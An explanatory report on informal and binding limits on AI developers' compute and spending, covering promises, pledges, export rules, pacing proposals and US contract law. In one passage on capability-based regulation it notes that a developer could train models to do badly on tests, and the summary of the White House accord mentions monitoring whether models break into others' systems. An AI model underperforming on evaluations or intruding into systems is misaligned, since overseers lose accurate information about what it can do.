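# Informal and written limits on AI developers' compute and spending, and whether they can be enforced

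## What is being limited, and the forms a limit can take

A limit on an AI developer's compute or spending caps the computing work, hardware or money that a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google may put into building and running AI systems. A government that wants a limit can ask for it in private, accept a public promise, sign a confidential agreement, issue an order or pass a law. These forms differ in what happens if a company exceeds the limit and whether anyone outside the company would find out.

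Suppose an official and a chief executive agree by telephone that the company will not double its training compute this year, and neither takes notes. In the autumn the official hears that the company has rented several new data centres and calls again. The chief executive answers that he only ever promised to be careful. The official has no document to show a court or leave to a successor. She can repeat the request or complain in public, where it will be her word against his. She can also put pressure on the company through an unrelated power, such as the government's choice of suppliers. The chief executive lacks proof too. If she remembers a promise not to grow at all, he cannot prove that he agreed only not to double. He also cannot show that the government asked for any limit, even if he turned away business to keep his word while a rival expanded.

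Neither of them is necessarily lying. "Training compute" may have meant the next big model to him and all of the company's experiments to her, and "this year" may have begun in January or on the day of the call. Even if their memories matched exactly, or a signed copy of the terms settled what they had agreed, the official still would not know how much compute the company used.

### Compute as work and as capacity

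*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, separates two meanings of "compute", the hardware that a developer needs and the number of operations that the hardware performs on a task. These operations are counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single step of arithmetic such as a multiplication. FLOP per second, written FLOP/s, is the rate at which hardware performs them. The article compares the number of operations to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed.

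A company can stockpile chips for later under a cap on total computation, or run the chips it has for longer under a cap on chips. For example, ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 FLOP/s do 10^26 FLOP in 10^7 seconds (about 116 days) at full speed, and five thousand of them reach the same total in twice the time.

Regulators can express capacity as a number of chips, as electrical power in megawatts, or as total processing performance (TPP), the measure in US export rules that combines a chip's operations per second with the bit length of each operation. Conversions between these units are approximate. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates a ten-megawatt facility with about 10,000 "H100-equivalents", the combined capacity of that many Nvidia H100 data-centre chips.

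How the company uses the capacity matters as much as the amount. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, using large quantities of data, until the model performs well. Inference is running the finished model to answer a request. Research covers the experiments, trial runs and data preparation that surround a big training run. One inference request needs far less compute than a training run, but a service with hundreds of millions of users can, over time, use several orders of magnitude more compute for inference than the training took.

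*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an illustrative example of how a developer might publicly account for its compute. In the example, 64% goes to research and development that makes models more capable, 19% goes to serving customers, 7% sits idle, and the rest goes to misuse monitoring and other research. Larsen and Dean wrote the proposal for the AI Futures Project, a group that models the pace of AI progress.

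These divisions affect what the telephone promise covers. Estimates of training compute usually include only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from general data, and leave out test runs and later refinement. The European Union's AI Act includes those later stages. A chief executive who keeps the final run below double could triple his company's experiments and truthfully say he kept his word. Inference and training also overlap, because a company can have one model write the text on which it trains the next. Larsen and Dean therefore separate out the customer traffic that the developer later trains on.

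### Why governments look at compute and money

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues for governing compute because chips are physical objects, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and hard to keep from anyone. Big clusters draw enough power for outsiders to detect them, governments can keep chips from buyers, the amount of compute can be measured, and a handful of firms dominate key steps in making the chips. Caputo (2025) adds that when progress came mainly from larger pre-training runs, regulators could tell which companies were scaling up by tracking their compute and energy use. They could also roughly estimate a run's results from "scaling laws", the observed relationships between the compute that goes into a model and the errors it makes.

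Spending is attractive to limit for similar reasons, because frontier development costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and spending on that scale leaves records such as invoices and leases. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, suggest that regulation might apply to any company whose yearly spending on AI research and development, or on compute, passes a set amount. They prefer this to rules triggered by the compute used for a single model, which they expect will not keep up with changes in training methods. However, a dollar buys more FLOP every year, so a fixed dollar ceiling permits a little more computing each year.

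Compute and spending both track capability only loosely. The compute used for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, so a promise not to double it would be a sharp restriction compared with that trend. But the article also cites research that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling the training budget every nine months. If that pace still holds, a company that froze its training compute for a year would still gain about as much capability as it would from using two and a half times the compute with unchanged algorithms.

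Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. Its gains came from new training methods and from the time it spent working on each question, which uses compute at inference. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and coding. They judge that o1-mini would almost certainly not have been covered by SB 1047, a California bill vetoed that same month, which set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP of training compute.

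Some therefore want governments to leave compute alone and regulate capability directly. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a company that a compute cap would constrain, takes this view, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. He wants an agency to block models that pass set levels of capability without matching gains in safety. Capability is difficult to measure, however, because a developer could train its models to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* acknowledges this problem but says auditors would probably catch the deception. It also argues for counting compute on political grounds, because applying one number to every frontier company gives a government little room to single out a firm it dislikes.

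Compute is a cruder guide to danger but easier to check, which probably matters more for a limit that somebody has to enforce. But if an official requests the limit in a private telephone call, it loses the political advantage, because rivals cannot tell whether the official asked the same of everyone.

### Limits, thresholds and allocation rules

A limit, or cap, is a quantity that the developer is not to exceed. The telephone promise, for example, sets the cap at twice last year's training compute. The essay Keep the Future Human proposes global limits on training and inference compute to prevent anyone from building superintelligence.

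A threshold is a quantity that developers may exceed, but extra duties apply when they do. *Keep the Future Human* proposes that companies operating in the United States register every training run above an estimated 10^25 FLOP with a federal agency. It describes this as a slightly stronger version of a rule in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which used 10^26 FLOP and which President Trump has since revoked. Under the proposal, a company could train at ten times the threshold as long as it registered the run. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues that training compute is best used as a filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, because it is too weak an indicator of harm to be the sole basis for a decision.

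An allocation rule restricts the share of a developer's compute that may go to a given use. Larsen and Dean model a 15% cap on capabilities research and development, the work that makes models more able. The AI Futures Project's proposal limits the same work indirectly, by setting minimum shares for other uses. For example, a company might have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research whose code and results it must publish, which leaves at most 5% for everything else.

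Limits on shares and limits on totals restrain different things. Suppose a developer holds 500,000 chips and devotes 64% of them, or 320,000, to capabilities research. A rule capping that research at 15% of the fleet cuts it to 75,000 chips. If the developer then quadruples its fleet to two million chips, it can use 300,000 for research, almost as many as before, without breaking the rule. A cap on the total would keep the fleet at 500,000 but let the company move any number of chips from serving customers to research.

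### Written, binding, visible

Whatever the quantity, three questions about a limit have independent answers.

*Is it written?* The terms of an unwritten limit exist only in speech or conduct.

In this report, a limit is binding if a regulator or court can punish a breach under existing law. Any other limit is informal, whether it is a spoken agreement, a signed one or part of a guidance document. A pledge is a written promise that its signatories do not intend to be legally binding.

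Limits differ in who can see them. Disclosure to the regulator gives only the regulator the information needed to judge compliance, while publication lets everyone see the terms of the limit or the record of compliance.

| Form | Written? | Binding? | Who can see the terms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken understanding | No | Rarely | The people who took part |
| Pledge | Yes | No | Usually everyone |
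| Confidential agreement | Yes | Only if a statute or contract law gives it force | The regulator and the developer |
| Published order | Yes | Yes, if the regulator had the power to issue it | Everyone |
| Statute | Yes | Yes | Everyone |

A written agreement can be signed and public and still be only a voluntary pledge. In September 2026 President Trump and senior figures from six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which Trump then posted online. He called it "morally binding", but *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that its steps are voluntary. A confidential agreement, by contrast, can be legally binding even if no outsider has read its terms.

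The last column of the table covers only the terms. The record of compliance can have a different audience, since a public statute can require filings that only the regulator sees. Under Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the public would get a general description of developers' security programmes, and a designated agency would get the details on request. In Larsen and Dean's scheme, by contrast, an independent auditor checks the company's account of its computing jobs, and the public receives the resulting percentages.

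Who needs to see a limit depends on who has to trust it. Disclosure to a regulator may be enough if the regulator has the power to punish. A rival deciding whether to hold back too cannot see what the regulator sees, and Larsen and Dean argue for publication partly because competitors could then believe a company that says it has slowed down. But publication could leak sensitive commercial and strategic information, which Sastry and colleagues list among the risks of governing compute. Neither disclosure nor publication ensures that a figure is true, so it also needs verification, which means checking the developer's declaration against evidence the developer does not fully control.

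The telephone agreement is unwritten, only the two people on the call heard it, and neither party could readily prove that it is legally binding. It is also the quickest limit to make and the only one in the table that needs no drafting. Whether a government should ever rely on one depends on three questions. Can anyone enforce an unwritten limit when nobody outside the company can see its books? How have informal and written limits fared in banking, Formula One, hospitals and car making, where people have tried both? What goes wrong when a company counts its own compute or money and somebody else has to check the count?

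## Compute and spending limits in AI so far

No Western government or AI developer appears to have confirmed an unwritten limit on compute or spending like the one in the telephone example. This is weak evidence that none exists, because a spoken limit leaves no document for a journalist to obtain and both parties have reasons to keep quiet. The official may not want rivals to ask why she approached one company and not another, and the company may not want investors to hear that it agreed to grow more slowly. An outsider who notices that a company has ordered fewer chips cannot tell whether it is keeping a promise or has run short of electricity.

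The closest reported case involves a supplier. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent in early November 2026, after US officials expressed concerns. The order of events suggests that these concerns led to the cancellation but does not prove it. If they did, the officials informally kept more compute from a Chinese developer than most published rules have, about two weeks before the United States had a rule on the subject.

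### Guidance in China, promises in Britain

The clearest examples of informal limits on what AI companies may buy come from Chinese authorities. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had told ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. In January 2026 Reuters reported that customs officials were telling agents that a more powerful Nvidia chip, the H200, could not enter the country, and that other officials had told technology companies to buy it only when necessary. Later that month Reuters reported that Beijing had approved a first batch of H200s for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Both outlets relied on unnamed sources, so the exact terms of the guidance are uncertain.

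Guidance of this kind is easier to enforce than the telephone promise because the chips have to cross a border, where customs officers can stop them whatever the buyer says. It is also easy to reverse, as the H200 approvals show. But it restricts whose chips a company buys without limiting its total compute, so a company that gave up Nvidia chips could still order as many Chinese ones as it could get. The guidance also did not end Chinese companies' demand for Nvidia chips to use abroad. ChinaTalk reports that ByteDance and Alibaba applied to the US government for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that US officials returned the applications without acting on them.

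An informal promise in Britain covered access to models rather than compute or spending, but it shows the problems that arise when two parties describe an agreement differently. In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the UK "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. After the AI summit at Bletchley Park that November, ministers spoke of an agreement to test models before release. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading laboratories were still releasing models without first giving Britain's AI Safety Institute access. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before deployment was a nice idea but very difficult to implement.

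Sunak's phrase left the timing of access unclear. "Early" access could mean a month before release or the first week after it, and "priority" access need not come before release. Because there was no published agreement between the government and each company, outsiders could not tell which laboratory had broken its word. The United States later put similar arrangements in writing. Engadget's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to provide US government with early AI* describes agreements that the three companies signed in May 2026 to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate new models, reportedly with some safeguards reduced or switched off. The signatures at least show that the companies agreed to something, but these agreements, like the British promises, do not limit how much compute a company uses to build the models it submits.

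### Companies' promises about their own compute

OpenAI made the best-known promise about compute in July 2023, when it set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort over the next four years. This was an allocation rule that OpenAI set for itself, and only OpenAI could check whether it was followed.

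In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and never gave it close to 20%. One source said nobody had told the team how to calculate the figure. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or a small share for three years with most of the compute arriving in the fourth. By then OpenAI had disbanded the team, after both its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote publicly that his team had at times struggled to get compute.

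Whether OpenAI broke the promise depends on how it is read. If it meant 20% every year, the reported refusals broke it within months. If most of the compute could come in the final year, OpenAI could not have broken it before July 2027, although disbanding the team made it hard to see who would use the compute. The words "to date" tie the promise to the compute OpenAI had in July 2023. If that compute had then doubled every year, a fifth of the original amount would have been 10% of the total after one year and 2.5% after three, so OpenAI could have kept its promise while safety research got a shrinking share. "Secured" may also have included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. Although the promise was written and public, no one could check it, because it had no agreed base or schedule and no outsider saw the records.

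Anthropic's delay of its next model raises the same problem about dates. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that the company had put off pre-training the model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if progress by January was not good enough. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Smaller-scale research continued, which Amodei acknowledged would make up for some of the lost time.

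The delay therefore restrains one very large training run but does not limit Anthropic's total compute. The chips that would have trained the model in November could run experiments or serve customers instead, and the run that starts in January can be as big as Anthropic likes. Amodei still called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026).

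Outsiders have little way of confirming the delay. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training begins. The post also cites the best evidence that the delay was real, which is Anthropic's S-1, the document it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. In it, Anthropic said it had recently chosen to delay pre-training a new model for more than a month. Because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, the post concludes that Anthropic probably did move something. The filing makes the delay more believable than the essay alone could, but the exact dates still rest on Anthropic's word.

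A severe secret limit on a developer's compute would be more likely to leave a trace in filings if the developer were publicly listed than if it were private. A company with public shareholders may have to describe a restriction that could hurt its revenue, even if it agreed to the restriction by telephone. The S-1 reportedly listed the delay among the risk factors. However, a company could hide the government's part in a limit by writing only a vague sentence about "slower capability gains."

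Anthropic has also adopted a smaller restraint. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research on more capable successors, though it may still use the model for safety work. The blog objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as capabilities research and what counts as safety research. Diario TI reports that Amodei presents all of these measures as experiments and makes no permanent commitment to them.

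### The White House pledges

AI companies have a mixed record since 2023 on their pledges to government, though these ought to be firmer than a company's promises to itself because someone else wants them kept. That year the Biden administration collected voluntary commitments from leading AI companies in areas including testing, security and research. Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight of these commitments, using only what the companies had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. On securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

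The method probably understates compliance, especially for security, because a company may protect its weights well and publish nothing about how. A low score still matters to anyone deciding whether to trust the pledge, because for most of the security commitment the public could not find out whether the companies had done what they promised. None of the eight commitments capped compute or spending, so the scores show only how companies treat pledges in general. A promise to limit growth would burden a company far more than a promise to publish a test report, so compliance would probably be worse.

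President Trump's administration got its own pledge, the White House accord, on 29 September 2026. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company should monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models, including whether they break into other people's systems. It should have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor or evaluator to check this too, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results. None of the layers mentions compute or money, and the accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

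Accounts differ on how strong the wording is. Mascellino and the news agency AP both say companies "should" take the steps. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* uses "must" and "mandates", but the passages it quotes contain no penalty that would justify those words. In those passages, the signatories say that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not a law requires it, and that it may later make sense to turn the steps into law.

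The accord is only 308 words long, which leaves companies a lot of discretion. It sets no numerical threshold for "robust internal controls", so a company with weak controls could claim to have met the standard. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government has not appointed a common auditor and that there is no single method of testing. When AP asked how the administration planned to monitor the companies, the White House did not answer directly. Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, told AP that the 2023 commitments at least included specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports, which the accord lacks. In her view, self-regulation has consistently failed. David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, called the accord "no substitute for hard law".

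The administration added dates on 3 December. According to the Singaporean broadcaster CNA (2026), the companies agreed to do three things by 31 December 2026: form the internal team, hire the external auditor, and announce how they would put their internal controls in place. They committed to minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance.

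These milestones make the pledge easier to test. A journalist can ask whether a company has hired an auditor by New Year's Eve, and who the auditor is. The quality of the audit is harder to judge. Graham Steele, a former assistant secretary at the US Treasury, warned AP that both internal teams and hired evaluators can come under undue pressure over their work. An auditor who monitors model safety would also have no reason to count the company's chips, so a developer could meet every deadline while multiplying its compute.

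### A binding limit on rented compute

The United States has a binding limit on the compute that Chinese companies and certain others can rent abroad. The limit is an export rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which took effect on 19 November 2026. It closed a gap in the older export controls, which restricted the sale of advanced chips to China but let Chinese companies use the same chips remotely in someone else's data centre.

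Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that the rule requires a supplier to get a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that they will give certain foreign entities remote access to more than 12 million in aggregate TPP, the capacity measure in US export rules. The count covers one data centre or several linked ones. The restricted entities are those located in, headquartered in or controlled from China or another country on a list known as Country Group D:5. The supplier also needs a licence if somebody else uses the rented chips to train or supply models for these entities, so a Chinese developer cannot avoid the rule by having a foreign partner do the training. Companies that already provide access above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

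Twelve million TPP is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, by ChinaTalk's conversion. That is less than a tenth of the capacity of the ten-megawatt facility that Koopmanschap and Barten use as their example. Because the limit is on capacity, a developer can partly make up for it by training for longer. If each chip performed 10^15 FLOP/s without interruption, 760 of them would do about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP in a year. Real training runs are much less efficient, but a developer within the limit could still approach 10^25 FLOP, the threshold for a frontier model in some proposals. It could not do so quickly or train several such models at once.

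The 12 million figure is a threshold, because a supplier may exceed it with a licence, but it becomes a cap whenever BIS refuses one. ChinaTalk reports that BIS expects about a hundred additional applications a year and will decide them case by case, with no stated factors. Although the rule is written, public and binding, it leaves the most important decision to officials, whose reasons may be no more visible than those of the official on the telephone.

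BIS has also dealt with companies that prefer not to know who their customers are. "Knowledge" under the rule includes being aware of a high probability. Suppliers have to ask whether a foreign data centre serves restricted customers, and if the data centre refuses to answer or cannot, the law presumes that the supplier knew, unless it resolves the doubt. In the telephone example, by contrast, silence protects the company, because the official has to prove a breach with records that she cannot see.

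The rule's effect depends on how many rented chips it reaches. ChinaTalk estimates that remote access makes up about a fifth of China's AI compute, and a third of the compute in clusters big enough to train the most advanced models. That third equals roughly 1.2 million H100s, more than 1,500 times the threshold. In ChinaTalk's model, every ten percentage points of this rented compute that the rule stops would delay China's frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028. The newsletter presents its figures as illustrative.

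There are several ways around the rule. It does not yet cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could rent chips in Virginia. It also requires no licence for compute used only for "commercial recommender systems", the software that ranks and suggests videos or products. This exemption could be very wide. DayOne, which runs the two largest data-centre sites in the Malaysian state of Johor, gets 69% of its revenue from a short-video company that ChinaTalk takes to be ByteDance, and someone would have to check that the chips are never used to train a language model. Chinese companies are also suspected of getting capacity through intermediaries. US authorities have confirmed a criminal investigation of one such firm, Megaspeed, which has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips.

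ChinaTalk also doubts whether the Commerce Department will want to enforce the rule, which the Treasury and the National Security Council directed. The department has abandoned limits before. In May 2025, BIS announced that it was dropping the AI Diffusion Rule, which had limited chip allocations for whole tiers of countries. Those limits remained in the regulations for another year and a half, until the November rule formally removed them, so a company that read only the regulations would have thought the limits were still binding.

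### Proposals for limits on American developers

Nothing comparable limits how much compute American developers may use themselves, although several people have proposed limits. The AI Futures Project wrote its plan after more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on pacing AI development. It believes the government could impose a simple version almost at once by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers. This would amount to a temporary pause, since no chips would be left for training.

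The AI Futures Project's longer-term plan is the allocation rule with minimums of 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research. Most of the detail concerns cheating. A developer could sell compute to a friendly company, have that company generate training data, and buy the data back, reporting the work as serving customers. The plan would therefore have companies agree to buy no AI-generated data from outside and to train on no customer data.

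The plan would require companies to publish the code and results of everything they run on the safety share. This spares the regulator from having to separate safety research from capabilities research, which would be difficult because many experiments are both. A company that used the safety share for capabilities work would pay for the experiment and then give the benefit to its rivals. One drawback, acknowledged in the proposal, is that companies may keep their best models and methods out of safety research to avoid revealing them, and the research may then be less informative about the systems that matter. The minimum share would start at about 5% and rise if the results were good.

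They also object that any fixed percentage gains most of its extra time while AI systems are still relatively weak. They would rather have that time later, once systems are powerful enough for mistakes to be catastrophic. One alternative they offer would let companies automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This limits what a model does without limiting the size of the computer. Anthropic's 14-day wait follows the same idea on a much smaller scale.

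Amodei prefers something closer to this alternative than to a cap on compute. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which announced the delay, outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier. The speed limit would stop a much more capable new model from helping to build its successors for an initial 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend.

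UA.News reports that to pace frontier development, Amodei also considers a legal limit on the compute companies use to make models more capable, but he prefers capability levels that an agency would choose. Diario TI notes that he suggests no values. Without them, nobody can tell whether his law would restrain the next model or only one several years away, so the proposal is easier for a developer to support than a specific number would be.

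OpenAI published its own statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. Written by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company, it argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. As UA.News describes the scheme, a company would move up through levels of capability and would have to show at each one that it could manage the risks, starting with whether people can see and understand what the model is doing. UA.News found no explanation of the government's role or of what would happen to a company that broke the rules, so the scheme appears to be a proposal for a pledge.

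OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Researchers often use a closely related number called pre-training loss, which is lower when predictions are better. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures going back to GPT-3.5 and proposed that laboratories each adopt common limits based partly on loss. Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing the company's own curve. Companies rarely release this information, but these two rivals did so within weeks of each other without any law requiring it.

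Kaplan thinks loss is excellent for research but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It describes a model after pre-training and doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code or solve scientific problems. A company could therefore stop at the agreed loss and keep improving its models by spending more on reinforcement learning. According to UA.News, Pachocki acknowledges that laboratories calculate loss differently. Two companies could report the same loss for models of different ability, much as the official and the chief executive used "training compute" for different things.

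### The case against limits

Critics of limits most often point to China. The Trump administration treats unrestrained development as the way to win the race, and even Amodei, who wants to slow down, rejects a full pause, partly to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. Freedom Bunker quotes him as saying that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A strict year-long limit on American developers could therefore erase that lead, while a six-week delay would use up about an eighth to a quarter of it.

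The AI Futures Project answers that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones by leaving them less to copy. Chinese developers train their models partly on the outputs of American models, and may steal algorithms and weights. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that the American lead is larger than Amodei allows and that there are ways to manage the risk. The export rule is one of them. ChinaTalk's estimate implies that if the rule stopped half of China's rented compute, it would set China's compute back by a little over five months by the end of 2028. ChinaTalk expects a smaller gap in capability, because companies that are behind can learn from the leaders. How much of its lead the United States would lose under a limit therefore depends heavily on whether Chinese progress comes from copying or from China's own research, and on whether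 officials enforce the export rule.

Domestic competition is a more immediate problem for voluntary limits. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November 2026, while Anthropic was delaying a training run. A company that holds back alone gives its rivals time to catch up and cannot make them hold back too. Amodei concludes that only a law will work, because one company that refuses to comply could endanger everyone.

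Others suspect that a law would benefit companies like his. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, argues in remarks quoted by Freedom Bunker that regulating frontier laboratories lets established companies with large legal teams write the rules and keep newcomers out. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of pursuing regulatory capture, in which a company shapes regulation to serve itself. Suspicion grew in October 2026 when a draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress leaked. The economist Alex Tabarrok finds the charge unconvincing because real capture usually happens slowly and in private, while the argument over AI is public.

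Most proposals exempt small companies. Anthropic's proposal, for example, would apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by companies that have over $500 million in AI revenue or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. Lawfare reports that start-ups dispute whether such exemptions spare them the burden of compliance.

Who gains from a cap on compute depends on its design. If every company may no more than double its compute, one with a million chips can add a million more and one with 10,000 can add only 10,000, so the ranking stays the same and the gap widens. A single ceiling for all companies would instead hold the leaders in place while smaller companies caught up. The promise in the telephone example limits growth, so an official who asked every developer for the same promise would protect the largest developers.

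Le Pogam also objects that Amodei has written at length about keeping AI under control but not at all about controlling the officials who could switch it off. Recent events give this worry some basis. According to Engadget, the Pentagon has sought to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company insisted on safeguards against the use of its technology for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. An official who can threaten a company's government business can make it accept an unwritten limit, and can use the same threat to obtain something unrelated to safety. If the rule is published, the company and its rivals can at least see what the government has asked for and challenge it.

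## What the law enforces when nothing is written down

The official in the telephone example could sue the company for breach of contract. She may not need a written contract, because American courts enforce many spoken contracts between private parties. But each side must have given or promised something in exchange. If she asked for restraint and offered nothing, the chief executive made a one-sided promise, and courts rarely enforce those.

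Most states require a signed document for a contract that can't be completed within a year of being made. If "this year" meant the twelve months after the call, a spoken agreement would just avoid this requirement, but an agreement made in October about the following calendar year would need a signed document. State law generally does not govern the federal government's contracts, so the requirement would matter more if one AI company made the promise to another.

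Proving definite terms is harder. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of American contract law that judges often follow, treats terms as certain enough if a court can tell from them whether a breach occurred and what remedy to give. A court cannot apply a promise not to double training compute without knowing last year's figure and which work counts. If the two sides honestly meant different things by "training compute", there may be no contract. The classic example is *Raffles v. Wichelhaus*, an 1864 English case about cotton due from Bombay on a ship called the Peerless. Two ships of that name sailed from Bombay, one in October and one in December. The buyer meant one and the seller meant the other, so the court let the buyer refuse the cotton.

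Both people on the call could testify, and a judge or jury would have to decide whom to believe. Telephone records would show only that they spoke. An email in which the chief executive told his staff to stay under twice last year's compute would help the official much more. She might obtain one by suing, because American civil procedure lets each side demand relevant documents from the other, including company records she could not otherwise see. But a judge may dismiss the case before that stage if her account of the agreement is too vague.

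Winning might not achieve much either. Courts usually award money for a breach based on what the other side lost, and the government would struggle to show how much money it lost from a training run that should not have happened. A judge might order the company to stop, but only if the run was still going.

### Who can make a promise for the government

An agreement with the US government also needs an official with actual authority, meaning power that a statute, a regulation or a superior has given her. Apparent authority, the power an outsider would reasonably assume someone has, is often enough to bind a private company but not the government.

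The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Crop Insurance Corp v. Merrill* (1947). In March 1945, Idaho farmers told a local committee acting for the government's crop insurer that they were planting 460 acres of spring wheat, 400 of them on land already sown with winter wheat. The committee said the whole crop was insurable. A regulation published seven weeks earlier excluded reseeded wheat, but the farmers did not know about it. Drought destroyed most of the crop in July, and the insurer refused to pay.

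The Court accepted that the farmers had reasonably believed what they heard, and assumed that a private insurer would have had to pay, but it still ruled for the government, five to four. It said that anyone who makes an arrangement with the government "takes the risk of having accurately ascertained" that the official is acting within her authority, even if the official herself does not know its limits. Justice Robert Jackson, dissenting, thought it absurd to expect farmers to read the Federal Register, the government's official journal of rules.

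Written advice does not solve the problem. Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder with a disability pension, asked the Navy how much he could earn as a school bus driver without losing the pension. A specialist told him that he would lose it only if he earned too much two years in a row, and gave him an official form with the same rule. But Congress had shortened the period to one year in 1982, so when Richmond worked overtime in 1986, he lost six months of payments, worth $3,993.

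In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), Richmond relied on estoppel, a doctrine that can stop people from going back on statements that others have acted on. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him because the Constitution allows payments from the Treasury only when Congress has authorised them. The Court added that it had reversed every finding of estoppel against the government that it had reviewed, but it declined to rule out all such claims in future.

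These cases matter most to a company that received a promise in return for its restraint. Suppose the official promised the chief executive an export licence if he held back, and he turned away business for a year, but the official's successor refused the licence. The rule about Treasury payments does not settle the company's case, because it wants a licence rather than money. But the *Richmond* judgment also cites a 1917 dispute in which a power company said officials had led it to believe it could build across a public forest. The Court held that officials' agreements could not bind the government to something the law did not permit. A federal appeals court also quoted the authority rule in *United States v. Zenith-Godley Company*, a case against companies, so the rule is not confined to farmers and pensioners.

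If the first official did have authority to make the agreement, the company could sue the government for money, but it probably could not make her successor perform it. In a 1949 case about surplus coal, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a court could order an official to carry out a government contract only if the official was exceeding statutory powers or acting unconstitutionally.

The authority rule can also hurt the government. If the official had no power to make the agreement, the government probably cannot enforce it as a contract unless someone with that power later approved it. Both sides therefore have reason to establish at the start which law the official is acting under.

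### What a statute can add

If a statute lets a regulator punish certain conduct, the regulator does not need a contract. Without such a statute, breaking even a clear promise to the regulator is not in itself an offence. Banking law lets regulators enforce written agreements with banks, but no comparable federal statute covers AI developers' compute.

The rules for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) are an example of what such a statute could require. CFIUS is a group of federal departments that reviews foreign investments for threats to national security, and it can allow an investment on conditions set out in a mitigation agreement. By law, these agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable, as a former CFIUS negotiator explains in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*.

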